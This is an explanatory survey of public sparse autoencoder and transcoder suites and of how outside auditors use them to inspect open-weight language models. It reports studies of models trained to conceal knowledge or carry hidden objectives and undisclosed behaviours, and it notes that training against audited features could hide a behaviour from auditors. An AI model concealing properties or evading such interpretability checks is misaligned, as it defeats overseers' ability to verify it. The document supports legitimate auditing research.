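# Public sparse autoencoder and transcoder suites as shared tools for outside audits of language models

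## What is a dictionary suite, and what would an auditor do with one?

A dictionary suite is a published set of small neural networks that translate a language model's internal state into features, which a person can inspect one at a time. Each network, called a dictionary, is either a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder. Google DeepMind, Alibaba, the non-profit lab EleutherAI, university groups and startups have trained suites for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and put them online so that others needn't train their own. External auditors, who examine a model without belonging to the organisation that built it, could use these suites too.

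A model may have learned something that an auditor can't readily see in its answers. To create a small example of this, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, to answer questions in a way that fits a female user but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, the model replied that it had no information. In examples the researchers picked for clarity, its internal state during that refusal carried strong signals for "female".

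Auditors can also look for knowledge that nobody planted in the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that withhold information on topics sensitive in China, and reports two protest-related features that activate when a prompt asks how people remember June 4, 1989.

More testing of outputs doesn't fully solve this. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during tests leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. This applies to claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden objective". They think behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present or to put bounds on bias. They also think that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is too immature to verify claims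 of absence on its own.

### Why raw activations are unreadable

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, a token's state is a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called the activation. An auditor with the model's weights can print this list but will learn very little from it.

Reading the numbers one by one can be uninformative, even though each belongs to one neuron or coordinate, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An auditor who sees only that this neuron is active can't tell which of those the model is representing.

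Their proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are present at a time, because the mixtures then rarely interfere with each other. On this view, someone studying the network should look for these directions. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language summary of the same work, lists DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text among the features found in one 512-neuron layer. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. An auditor can also leave that question open, provided the description holds up under testing.

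### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

If x has n numbers, f has M, with M much larger than n. Each column of W_dec is one learned direction, so the second line just adds up directions, each scaled by its strength. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

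loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The two terms pull against each other. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of features, and the result would be as unreadable as the neurons were.

The activation function σ determines which features count as active, and the public suites use different ones. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) brought it to language models. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), zeroes any value below a threshold learned separately for each feature.

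TopK and JumpReLU were developed to avoid a side effect of how ReLU dictionaries are trained. ReLU training usually includes an L1 penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which reduces the strengths as well as the number of active features. The strengths end up too small, which makes the reconstruction worse. TopK needs no penalty because k fixes the number of active features. JumpReLU allows a direct penalty on that number, but the number changes in jumps and so has no slope that training can use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the slope of the average loss instead. In the output, the number of active features varies from token to token with JumpReLU but stays constant with TopK.

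### A worked example

For example, an activation might be the four numbers x = (5.1, 2.2, 1.8, 1.9), and a dictionary might have six features. To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder in this example uses the same directions as the decoder, and the decoder bias is zero. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each feature's direction and adds that feature's bias.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder bias | Before σ | ReLU | TopK (k = 2) or JumpReLU (threshold 0.5) |
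|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −1.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With TopK or JumpReLU, two features are active. The decoder adds 3.1 times direction 1 to 4.0 times direction 5 and gets x̂ = (5.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0). This leaves a residual of (0, 0.2, −0.2, −0.1), for a squared error of 0.09. ReLU would also keep feature 2, which cuts the squared error to 0.05 but makes three features active. With a penalty of λ per active feature, keeping feature 2 lowers the total loss only if λ is below 0.04.

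If feature 1 tends to be active on contracts and feature 5 on French text, the auditor can read four opaque numbers as "French, and legal language". The leftover can't be read this way, so an auditor who looks only at features will miss anything the model represents there.

Three measurements describe a dictionary in these terms. Width is the number of features, six here and anywhere from about 16,000 to about a million in the Gemma Scope 2 suite. L0 is the average number active on one token, two here. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation:

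FVU = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²

An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of one is no better than guessing the average. If the average activation in the toy case were (2, 2, 2, 2), its FVU would be 0.09/9.70, or about 0.009. Real dictionaries do much worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an FVU of 0.226 at an L0 of 38 and 0.186 at an L0 of 76 for two public dictionaries of about 16,000 features on layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. Doubling the number of active features lowered the FVU by four percentage points.

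FVU treats all errors alike, but a small error can have a large effect on the model's output. So developers also replace the real activation with the reconstruction as the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions get. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature SAE, prediction quality fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

### What a transcoder does differently

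A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, and learns to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the last term is the L1 penalty. An SAE describes a state the model is in. A transcoder approximates a step the model takes, which makes it the better tool for asking how one feature leads to another.

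Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with surnames. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that an early feature for Polish surnames switches on some later feature. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, that result holds for that prompt. It leaves open whether English surnames would do the same, because the MLP between the two features behaves differently on each input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of the early feature to the later one is a product: the early feature's strength on this prompt, times the overlap between its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. The overlap is a fixed number that anyone can compute from the weights, without running a prompt. (Influence that travels between tokens goes through the model's attention heads and needs a separate calculation.)

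The public suites include two variants, skip transcoders and crosscoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), from EleutherAI, introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a term W_skip x to the output. This term captures the roughly linear part of the MLP, so the features don't have to represent it. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on several layers, or several models, at once.

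### An audit, step by step

The auditor first picks a layer and a dictionary. This requires no access to the model, only knowledge of which dictionaries are available, and that availability can determine which models get studied. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, worked with models that already had public SAEs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually concrete procedure. Its targets are 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, that the models don't disclose when asked. For the larger targets, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, *AuditBench* uses public SAEs from the startup Goodfire to read layer 50.

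The auditor then runs prompts through the model and records the activations at the chosen layer. Sheshadri and colleagues used 50 generic prompts. This step requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights or activations, whereas an ordinary chat interface returns only text. The choice of prompt matters because a dictionary can only describe what the model is representing when the activations are recorded. Cywiński and colleagues found that asking directly for the secret can backfire, since the model can refuse without drawing on the secret. A question whose answer depends on the hidden knowledge is more likely to work.

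The encoder then converts the recorded activations into feature strengths, and the auditor ranks them. This needs only the dictionary and the saved activations. Ranking by strength alone tends to favour features that are active on nearly everything, so Cywiński and colleagues borrowed a formula from document search:

score = (average strength on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the feature is active. A feature with strength 8 that is active on half of all tokens scores 5.5. One with strength 2 that is active on one token in 10,000 scores 18.4 and goes to the top. Another approach, which the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, describes for Alibaba's models, is to run one set of prompts that shows the suspected behaviour and one that doesn't, and look for the features with the largest difference. That works well if the auditor already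 has a suspicion. Without one the lists get long. Sheshadri and colleagues took the top 50 features at every token, which for 50 prompts of twenty tokens each would come to 50,000 entries, and they had a language model throw out the positions where the features had no common theme.

The auditor next reads the labels, which are short descriptions of features, nearly always written by a machine. If someone has already published the labels, the auditor can read them without running the model. Paulo and colleagues made theirs by showing a language model 40 text snippets that activated the feature, from weakly to strongly, and asking what the snippets had in common. To score a label, they gave it to a language model with 50 snippets that activate the feature and 50 that don't, and asked which were which. Labels for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B scored about 76 percent, compared with about 50 percent for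 guessing.

A label is a hypothesis, and some labels are wrong in ways the score won't catch. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" is too broad, but it still scored highly under an earlier method. The easiest way to guard against this is to read the top example snippets. Labels also depend on the snippets used to generate them. In the study of censored models, the researchers removed snippets about sensitive Chinese topics before generating labels, so that the labels couldn't reveal the answer.

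The last step is to test the suspicion by changing the feature and watching what happens, which again requires the model, this time with the ability to write into its activations as it runs. The usual method, steering, adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activation h:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In the worked example, removing feature 5 means subtracting 4.0 times its direction from x, which leaves (3.1, 0.2, −0.2, −0.1). This removes only that feature, so x still contains the leftover error, which is the part the dictionary missed.

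The Qwen Team describe a case that covers most of these steps. A Qwen3 model answered an English prompt but drifted into Chinese partway through. The team ranked the features active on the faulty answer and found feature 6159, a Chinese-language feature. When they suppressed it, the model answered in English. This is one selected case, and the fault was already visible in the output, which it would not be for an auditor looking for hidden behaviour.

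Amplifying a feature and suppressing it also support different conclusions. If amplifying a feature produces flattery, that direction can cause flattery, but the model may not use it in ordinary operation. If suppressing the feature makes existing flattery disappear, that is better evidence that the model was relying on it, as long as the intervention hasn't damaged the model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) uses two checks to guard against this. The behaviour should move steadily in one direction as the intervention gets stronger, and answers to unrelated prompts should stay the same.

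### In what sense a dictionary is a shared good

A published dictionary is a file, so one auditor can use it without leaving less for others (economists call such a good non-rival). Whoever trained it paid the training cost once, however many people download it. This was much of the reason for releasing suites. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training a comprehensive suite was limiting research outside industry, and they released theirs under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

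Auditors can also share what they learn about a dictionary's features. Once someone has established what feature 6159 responds to, anyone with the same file can use the result and check it by running the same prompts through the same model. If each auditor trained a private SAE, their features would have no common numbering, and they would have to match them up before comparing findings. But if a shared dictionary has no feature for some concept, all the auditors using it will miss that concept, and their agreement will look like stronger evidence than it is.

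Each auditor still has to run the model, choose prompts and test their own suspicions. A suite is also shared only among users of one model. As Wu and Che complain, an auditor who turns to a new model usually has to start over with a new SAE and new labels.

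## What have developers released for their own open models?

Google DeepMind has published two dictionary suites for its Gemma models, and Alibaba has published one for Qwen. A developer can train dictionaries on the kind of text its model learned from, which outsiders usually can't get. It also decides which layers and versions of the model to cover, and an auditor who uses the suite is limited to those. But the model's weights are open too, so the auditor can at least test the dictionaries against the model.

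### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July for Gemma 2, its open-weight family at the time. According to Lieberum and colleagues, earlier SAE work on modern models had mostly dealt with a single layer, and much of it used proprietary models that outsiders couldn't build on. Their main release had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. They trained most of these SAEs at several levels of sparsity, for a total of over 2,000.

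For the 2B and 9B models, the suite covers every layer at three sites. One is the residual stream, the running state of a token that each layer reads from and adds to. The other two are the outputs of each layer's two main parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP. Lieberum and colleagues wanted complete coverage because tracing a computation through the model requires dictionaries at every step.

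They also found that replacing the residual stream with a dictionary's reconstruction worsened the model's predictions more than replacing one attention or MLP output did. They conjectured that this is because every later layer depends on the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP output is only a small part of it.

Coverage outside the two smaller base models was thin. The 27B model got SAEs at only three layers, for the residual stream alone and at one width. The coverage table lists 431 SAEs in total, not counting sparsity variants, and only six are for an instruct model (three layers of the 9B, at two widths each). This limits audits because the public mostly uses instruct models, and behaviors such as refusal and flattery depend heavily on the training that turns a base model into an instruct model.

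Gemma Scope is still unusually good for studying the effect of width, the number of features in an SAE. Lieberum and colleagues trained residual-stream SAEs at seven widths, doubling each time from about 16,000 features to about a million, at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B. In a wider SAE, a broad feature often divides into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For instance, a single feature for legal text might become separate features for contracts and court rulings. An auditor can compare SAEs of different widths at the same layer to check whether a finding depends on how finely the features are split.

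Each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous generation. The suite also included one set of transcoders, for the 2B model.

### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, fills most of these gaps. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries for the base and instruct versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B). Each layer of these ten models has twelve SAEs, which cover the same three sites in two widths and at two sparsity levels. Each layer also has eight transcoders, in the same widths and sparsity levels, with and without a skip connection.

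Each model has a wider choice of SAEs at four layers, about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through. The SAEs at these layers come at three sparsity levels, and those for the residual stream have up to about a million features.

For the instruct models, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base dictionaries on chats. The user prompts came from two public datasets, and the Gemma models wrote the responses.

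### What the new training methods are for

Three changes to the training affect what an auditor sees. The first is to the sparsity penalty. For the original suite, the team tried various penalty strengths λ and took whatever L0 came out. For the new one, they chose a target number of active features, L*, and penalised deviations from it:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2/L*) (L0 − L*)²

With a target of 50, a token with 40 or 60 active features adds 4λ to the loss, and one with 80 adds 36λ. Going below the target therefore no longer reduces the penalty. As a result, dictionaries at different layers have roughly the same L0, which makes it easier for an auditor to compare their feature lists.

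McDougall and colleagues also added a smaller penalty on features that are active too often, which would otherwise clutter the auditor's list. An aggressive version of this penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10 percent of tokens. In their tests on the 1B base model, features that were active more often scored slightly worse on interpretability. However, a dictionary trained this way may have trouble giving a single feature to something that is true of more than a tenth of all tokens, such as "the assistant is speaking" in a set of chats.

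The third change is Matryoshka training, which was meant to reduce feature absorption, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. For example, suppose a dictionary has one feature for dogs and another for poodles. Both should be active on a text about a poodle, but the sparsity penalty favors using fewer features, so training can fold the "dog" direction into the poodle feature and leave the dog feature inactive. The dog feature then looks fine on most examples but misses poodles. An auditor who relied on a general feature for deception could miss one particular kind of deception for the same reason.

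Matryoshka training puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. If m₁ < m₂ < … < M are the chosen cut-off points and x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone, the reconstruction part of the loss becomes

‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_M‖²

If the dog feature is in the first group and the poodle feature is in a later one, the first group has to represent the poodle without the poodle feature, so the dog feature has to be active. This makes absorption less common but doesn't rule it out, since one feature can still absorb another in the same group.

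McDougall and colleagues then briefly fine-tuned a few of the dictionaries with a loss that also measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. They aimed to favour features that affect what the model does next.

### Tools for tracing computation

Gemma Scope 2 goes furthest beyond the other two suites in its transcoders, the dictionaries suited to tracing how one feature leads to another. McDougall and colleagues found that adding the skip term W_skip x gave lower reconstruction error at a given L0. But some of the computation then goes through W_skip and doesn't appear as an active feature, so an auditor has to account for it separately. This isn't hard, because W_skip is a fixed matrix that applies the same transformation to every input.

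A model may build up one concept over several layers. Ordinary transcoders will then have a separate feature for it at each layer, filling the auditor's diagram with near-duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder can avoid this because it predicts the MLP outputs of all the layers together. Each feature reads the MLP's input at one layer and can contribute to the output there and at every later layer, so one feature can replace the separate ones.

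McDougall and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder on a prompt about a made-up "National Data Authority", where the 1B instruct model has to complete the abbreviation. They drew an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced the answer and by how much. With the cross-layer transcoder, fewer features accounted for the same share of the total influence, and skip connections helped both kinds. This is one prompt on a small model, but they found the same general pattern as Anthropic had in earlier work, where cross-layer transcoders gave graphs with fewer features and links.

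Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the 270M and 1B models. They need a decoder for every pair of layers, so their size grows with the square of the model's depth. A 26-layer model needs 351 decoders, counting each layer's link to itself, and a 62-layer model needs 1,953. The larger models, which most resemble the ones people use, therefore lack the neatest tracing tool, although ordinary and skip transcoders cover them.

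Every size also has a crosscoder trained on the residual stream at the four selected layers together. McDougall and colleagues call it "weakly causal" because each feature reads from one of the four layers and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones. A later layer therefore can't influence how the dictionary describes an earlier one. An auditor can use the crosscoder to follow a concept through the model without matching features from four separate SAEs. For one combination of width and sparsity, the team also published versions trained from different random starting points. An auditor has reason to distrust a suspicious feature that appears in only one of these versions.

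### What DeepMind recommends, and what it has stopped doing

For finding features linked to a behaviour, Google DeepMind recommends the residual-stream SAEs at the four selected layers, with about 262,000 features (the technical paper writes 256k) and a medium L0 of 30 to 60. The model card by McDougall and colleagues also suggests the 64k width. For tracing computation, Google DeepMind recommends the transcoders with skip connections on every layer. A width of 16k may be the practical choice, because the computing resources needed to build graphs of the computation rise quickly for larger models.

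DeepMind's recommended medium L0 setting is available only at four selected layers. The SAEs that cover every layer have target L0 values of 10 and 100. If a behaviour is clearest at a layer outside those four, an auditor has to study it with a dictionary that is sparser or denser than DeepMind recommends.

In the same announcement, the team said it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but still hoped the suite would be useful. McDougall and colleagues write in the technical paper that they are less excited about new SAE designs and more interested in practical uses such as debugging strange behaviour. Their open problems include finding tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines, and testing whether SAEs can reveal that a model is pursuing a hidden goal. DeepMind therefore published its most complete suite after shifting its own focus away from this research,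 and before anyone had settled whether such suites beat simpler methods.

Auditors can also look at features from the suite by McDougall and colleagues without downloading anything, through a demo on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries. The demo focuses on safety-relevant features in the 27B instruct model.

### Qwen-Scope

Alibaba released Qwen-Scope in April 2026, and the Qwen Team published a paper on it in May. The suite has 14 groups of SAEs, two for each of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. All are TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with either 50 or 100 active features per token, and the suite includes no transcoders.

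Each group has one SAE per layer, so the total follows from the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Widths | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 32k | 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 64k | 72 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 48 | 32k and 128k | 96 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 24 | 32k | 48 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 64k | 64 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 80k | 128 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 40 | 32k and 128k | 80 |
| Total | | | 544 |

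The two models with "A3B" in their names are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. Neither Gemma suite covers a model of this kind. For the A3B models, the Qwen Team added a wider dictionary to capture finer distinctions. The narrow dictionary always has 50 active features and the wider one has 100, so an auditor who gets different results from the two dictionaries can't tell whether width or sparsity is responsible. For the other five models, the two SAEs at a layer differ only in sparsity.

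Alibaba trained its SAEs on the base versions of six of the seven models and on the instruct version of the seventh, Qwen3.5 27B. Unlike Gemma 3, no Qwen model therefore has SAEs for both its base and instruct versions. The Qwen Team writes in the model card that using the base SAEs on later versions of a model is reasonable in most situations, and an auditor of any other Qwen chat model has to rely on that claim.

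The training data was a sample of Alibaba's in-house pretraining text. Alibaba Cloud puts the sample at 0.5 billion tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for each SAE in the original Gemma Scope. The Qwen Team also filtered out extremely large activations, which mostly occur at the first token of a text, but didn't publish the cut-off. When *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* re-tested six of the SAEs, it had to try three different cut-offs. Layer numbers also differ by one between the paper, which counts from 1, and the files, which count from 0.

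### What Alibaba did with its own dictionaries

Most of the Qwen-Scope paper is about using features to develop models, but some of its experiments are also useful guides for auditors. The simplest is the toxicity classifier.

The Qwen Team took 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages from a public dataset, half of them toxic. They used 4,000 per language to find features and kept 1,000 for the test. For each feature, they computed

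Δ = (share of toxic texts that activate it) − (share of clean texts that activate it)

and kept between one and ten features with the highest values at a given layer. They then classed a new text as toxic if any of these features was active on any token. They didn't train a classifier or need to know what the features meant.

On English texts, the best layer reached an F1 score above 0.90 in both Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts caught, and calling every text toxic would score 0.67 on this test. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores slightly inflates the result, but the layer with the single largest Δ, which can be chosen in advance, usually did about as well. Finding features with a tenth as many texts kept about 99 percent of the performance. Features found in English transferred fairly well to Russian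 and French but much less well to Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

This is good evidence that the dictionaries contain usable features for a property people can already recognise, but weaker evidence that they help auditors find hidden behaviour, where there are no labelled examples to start from.

The Qwen Team also looked for the cause of endless repetition, a rare fault in which a model gets stuck in a loop. They found features whose activation rose sharply when the loop began. Amplifying these features caused repetition, and suppressing them reduced it. The same features were also active during harmless repetition, which the team had not expected, such as when a user asked the model to repeat a question or when it copied out the options of a multiple-choice test. An auditor who stopped after the causal test might have labelled the features "malfunction", because seeing that they represent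 repetition in general requires ordinary examples as well as faulty ones.

The dictionaries can also show which features a set of prompts fails to activate. For Qwen3 8B, the Qwen Team listed features whose labels looked relevant to safety and checked which of them a sample of safety-training prompts never activated. They then generated examples to target those missing features. A model trained on 4,000 of these examples plus 4,000 ordinary safety examples handled 77.75 percent of safety tests correctly, compared with 72 percent when the added examples were safety-related but untargeted. Auditors could use the same check to find safety-related features that their own test prompts never activate.

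Alibaba's Qwen Team also used features as training targets. To stop models from slipping into the wrong language, the team fine-tuned them with an extra penalty on the features for that language. Unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81 to 0.22 percent of responses in Qwen3 1.7B, and from 0.96 to 0.66 percent in Qwen3 8B. The team measured the behaviour itself, so the improvement is real. But a developer can train a model against the same features an auditor plans to read. If a feature is inactive after such training, the behaviour could be gone, or the model could now represent it in some other way.

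### Licences

Both Gemma suites have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the dictionaries, including commercially, if they give credit. The licence covers only the dictionaries. As Lieberum and colleagues point out, the Gemma 2 models have a separate custom licence, and an auditor needs to comply with both.

Qwen-Scope comes with more conditions. Its model card lists a "qwen" licence and adds a warning that also appears in the paper. Alibaba prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also prohibits using them to generate harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values", such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory or inflammatory content. Anyone who breaks these terms automatically loses authorisation, and the project owner has the final say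 on how to interpret them.

This probably changes little for an academic who publishes results. The effect is less clear for an auditor working for a regulator, a newspaper or a company deciding whether to buy a product. Steering a model to test a suspicion arguably interferes with its capabilities, and Alibaba decides whether a commercial audit counts as scientific research. The second clause could be a problem for research on political censorship, because that research tries to get the model to produce what it withholds. Nothing in the paper or the model card indicates that Alibaba intends to use the terms against auditors. Still, an auditor whose findings might embarrass the company would be relying on its interpretation of the terms.

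Alibaba Cloud has a general licence with a similar name, the *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which requires separate permission for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users. If the model card refers to this licence, the limit would rarely affect an auditor.

### The three suites compared

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
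| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B |
| SAE sites | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | Residual stream |
| Other dictionaries | Transcoders for 2B | Transcoders on every layer, with and without skip; crosscoders on four layers; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | None |
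| Widths | 16k to 1 million | 16k to 1 million | 32k to 128k |
| Base or instruct | Base; three layers of 9B instruct | Both | Base, except Qwen3.5 27B (instruct only) |
| Training data | Text like Gemma 1's pretraining data | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data; chats for instruct models | Sample of in-house pretraining data |
| Licence | CC-BY-4.0 | CC-BY-4.0 | Qwen licence with restrictions on use |

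Gemma Scope 2 is the best choice for an auditor who wants to know where a behaviour came from. Its instruct dictionaries started as copies of the base ones, so the auditor can run the same prompts through both versions of a model and see which features chat training made stronger or weaker. The auditor can then use the transcoders to look for the steps that lead to the answer. Neither of the other suites supports both analyses, and the original Gemma Scope supports each only in part.

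Qwen-Scope is the only one of the three that works on mixture-of-experts models or on models from a Chinese developer. It also has SAEs with 50 active features at every layer, so an auditor can scan a whole Qwen model with the same setting. DeepMind recommends a range that includes 50, but provides SAEs in that range at only four layers per model. However, auditors of Qwen models have no published transcoders for tracing what produced a feature.

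The older Gemma Scope has the seven-width series and a longer record of use. In their announcement of the second suite, McDougall and colleagues point to studies that used the first to investigate hallucination, uncover secrets stored in a model and train safer models. Auditors learning the method can repeat published work on Gemma 2 and check their results against it, but those models are more than two years old.

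The two newer suites are about equally easy to start using. SAELens, a free software library, loads Gemma Scope 2, and Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page lists the Qwen dictionaries available in SAELens for each layer of that model. People can also browse the Qwen Team's features on Neuronpedia, but to see which features their own text activates, they have to run the model themselves.

### No official suite for Gemma 4

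Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemma 4* (2026), but DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a sparse autoencoder or transcoder suite for it. In August, Google's documentation for Gemma Scope, the project that Lieberum and colleagues began, still listed only the original suite for Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3. Gemma 4 was still the current family in November, according to *Google Gemma Open Models*, Google DeepMind's official documentation site.

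A new suite could still come despite the delay, since Gemma Scope 2 appeared about nine months after Gemma 3. But DeepMind has given SAE research a lower priority, which makes a third suite less certain than the first two releases would suggest. Alibaba has also released a model newer than any that Qwen-Scope covers, described in eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

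Auditors studying Gemma 4 have had to train their own dictionaries or get them from someone other than Google. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, used Google's Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2. Google had released no dictionaries for the smallest Gemma 4 model, so the team trained an SAE from scratch.

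## What have outside groups built for models they did not make?

When Meta released its Llama 3 models in 2024, it published the weights without any dictionaries. Researchers used Llama a lot, so a university team in Shanghai, the non-profit EleutherAI and the startup Goodfire trained their own. Individual researchers have since done the same for models from Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. They didn't have the developers' training text, so they have mostly used public collections of web pages or chats.

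### Llama Scope

Llama 3.1 8B has the fullest outside coverage of any model. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), a team from Fudan University and two other Shanghai institutes, published 256 dictionaries for its base version. These cover all 32 layers, at four sites per layer and in two widths (about 32,000 and 131,000 features). Three of the sites are the ones Gemma Scope uses, and the dictionaries at the fourth are transcoders for the MLP. The team calls all 256 "SAEs", but 64 are transcoders. Because the release includes both kinds, an auditor can use it to find a feature and to trace what led to it.

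He et al. trained their dictionaries with TopK, keeping 50 features per token, and then converted them to JumpReLU with a threshold that leaves 50 features active on average. After the conversion, a feature stays active if its own strength passes the threshold, even when 50 others are stronger on that token and TopK would have dropped it. This helps an auditor who is looking for something faint. Compared with ordinary ReLU dictionaries at three layers, the TopK ones reconstructed activations equally well or better with 50 active features per token instead of about 150, which leaves an auditor fewer to read.

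Their figures for "explained variance" need some care, because the formula divides the error by a larger number than FVU does:

EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Dividing the squared error by ‖x‖² gives a dictionary credit for reproducing the average activation, which FVU doesn't. In the worked example, the squared error of 0.09 was about 0.9 percent of the variation around the average but only 0.24 percent of ‖x‖². An auditor who compares Llama Scope with another suite should recompute one of the two figures so that both use the same measure.

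To check whether the features were understandable, the team sampled 768 of them, half from TopK dictionaries and half from ReLU ones. GPT-4o read the 20 snippets that activated each feature most strongly, described the feature and rated how consistent the pattern was. The two kinds of dictionary scored about equally well. The team also examined some of the features themselves and found no discernible pattern in about 10 percent of those. They acknowledge that strong activations reveal little about what a feature does when it is weakly active, as it may well be in an audit.

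The wider dictionary captured more detail. At layer 15, it had a feature that was active only on Brexit, while the closest match in the narrow dictionary was a general feature for historical movements. An auditor with only the narrow dictionary would have seen that the model was representing some political event, but not which one.

He and colleagues also tested the dictionaries on two kinds of text they hadn't trained them on. The first was documents longer than the training texts, which stopped at 1,024 tokens. Near the end of 8,192-token documents, the dictionaries did slightly worse, with reconstruction error 12 percent higher than on the training data and 55 active features instead of 50.

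For the second test, He and colleagues ran 4,000 chat histories through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, replacing its residual-stream activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions. Only the last layer's dictionaries did noticeably worse. At layer 15, using the wide dictionary's reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model on ordinary text and by 0.090 in the instruct model on chats. The team warns against concluding that the dictionaries suit the instruct model better, because chats may be easier to predict from an imperfectly reconstructed activation. The test also measures average loss, which would hardly change if the dictionaries completely missed a rare behaviour introduced by chat training.

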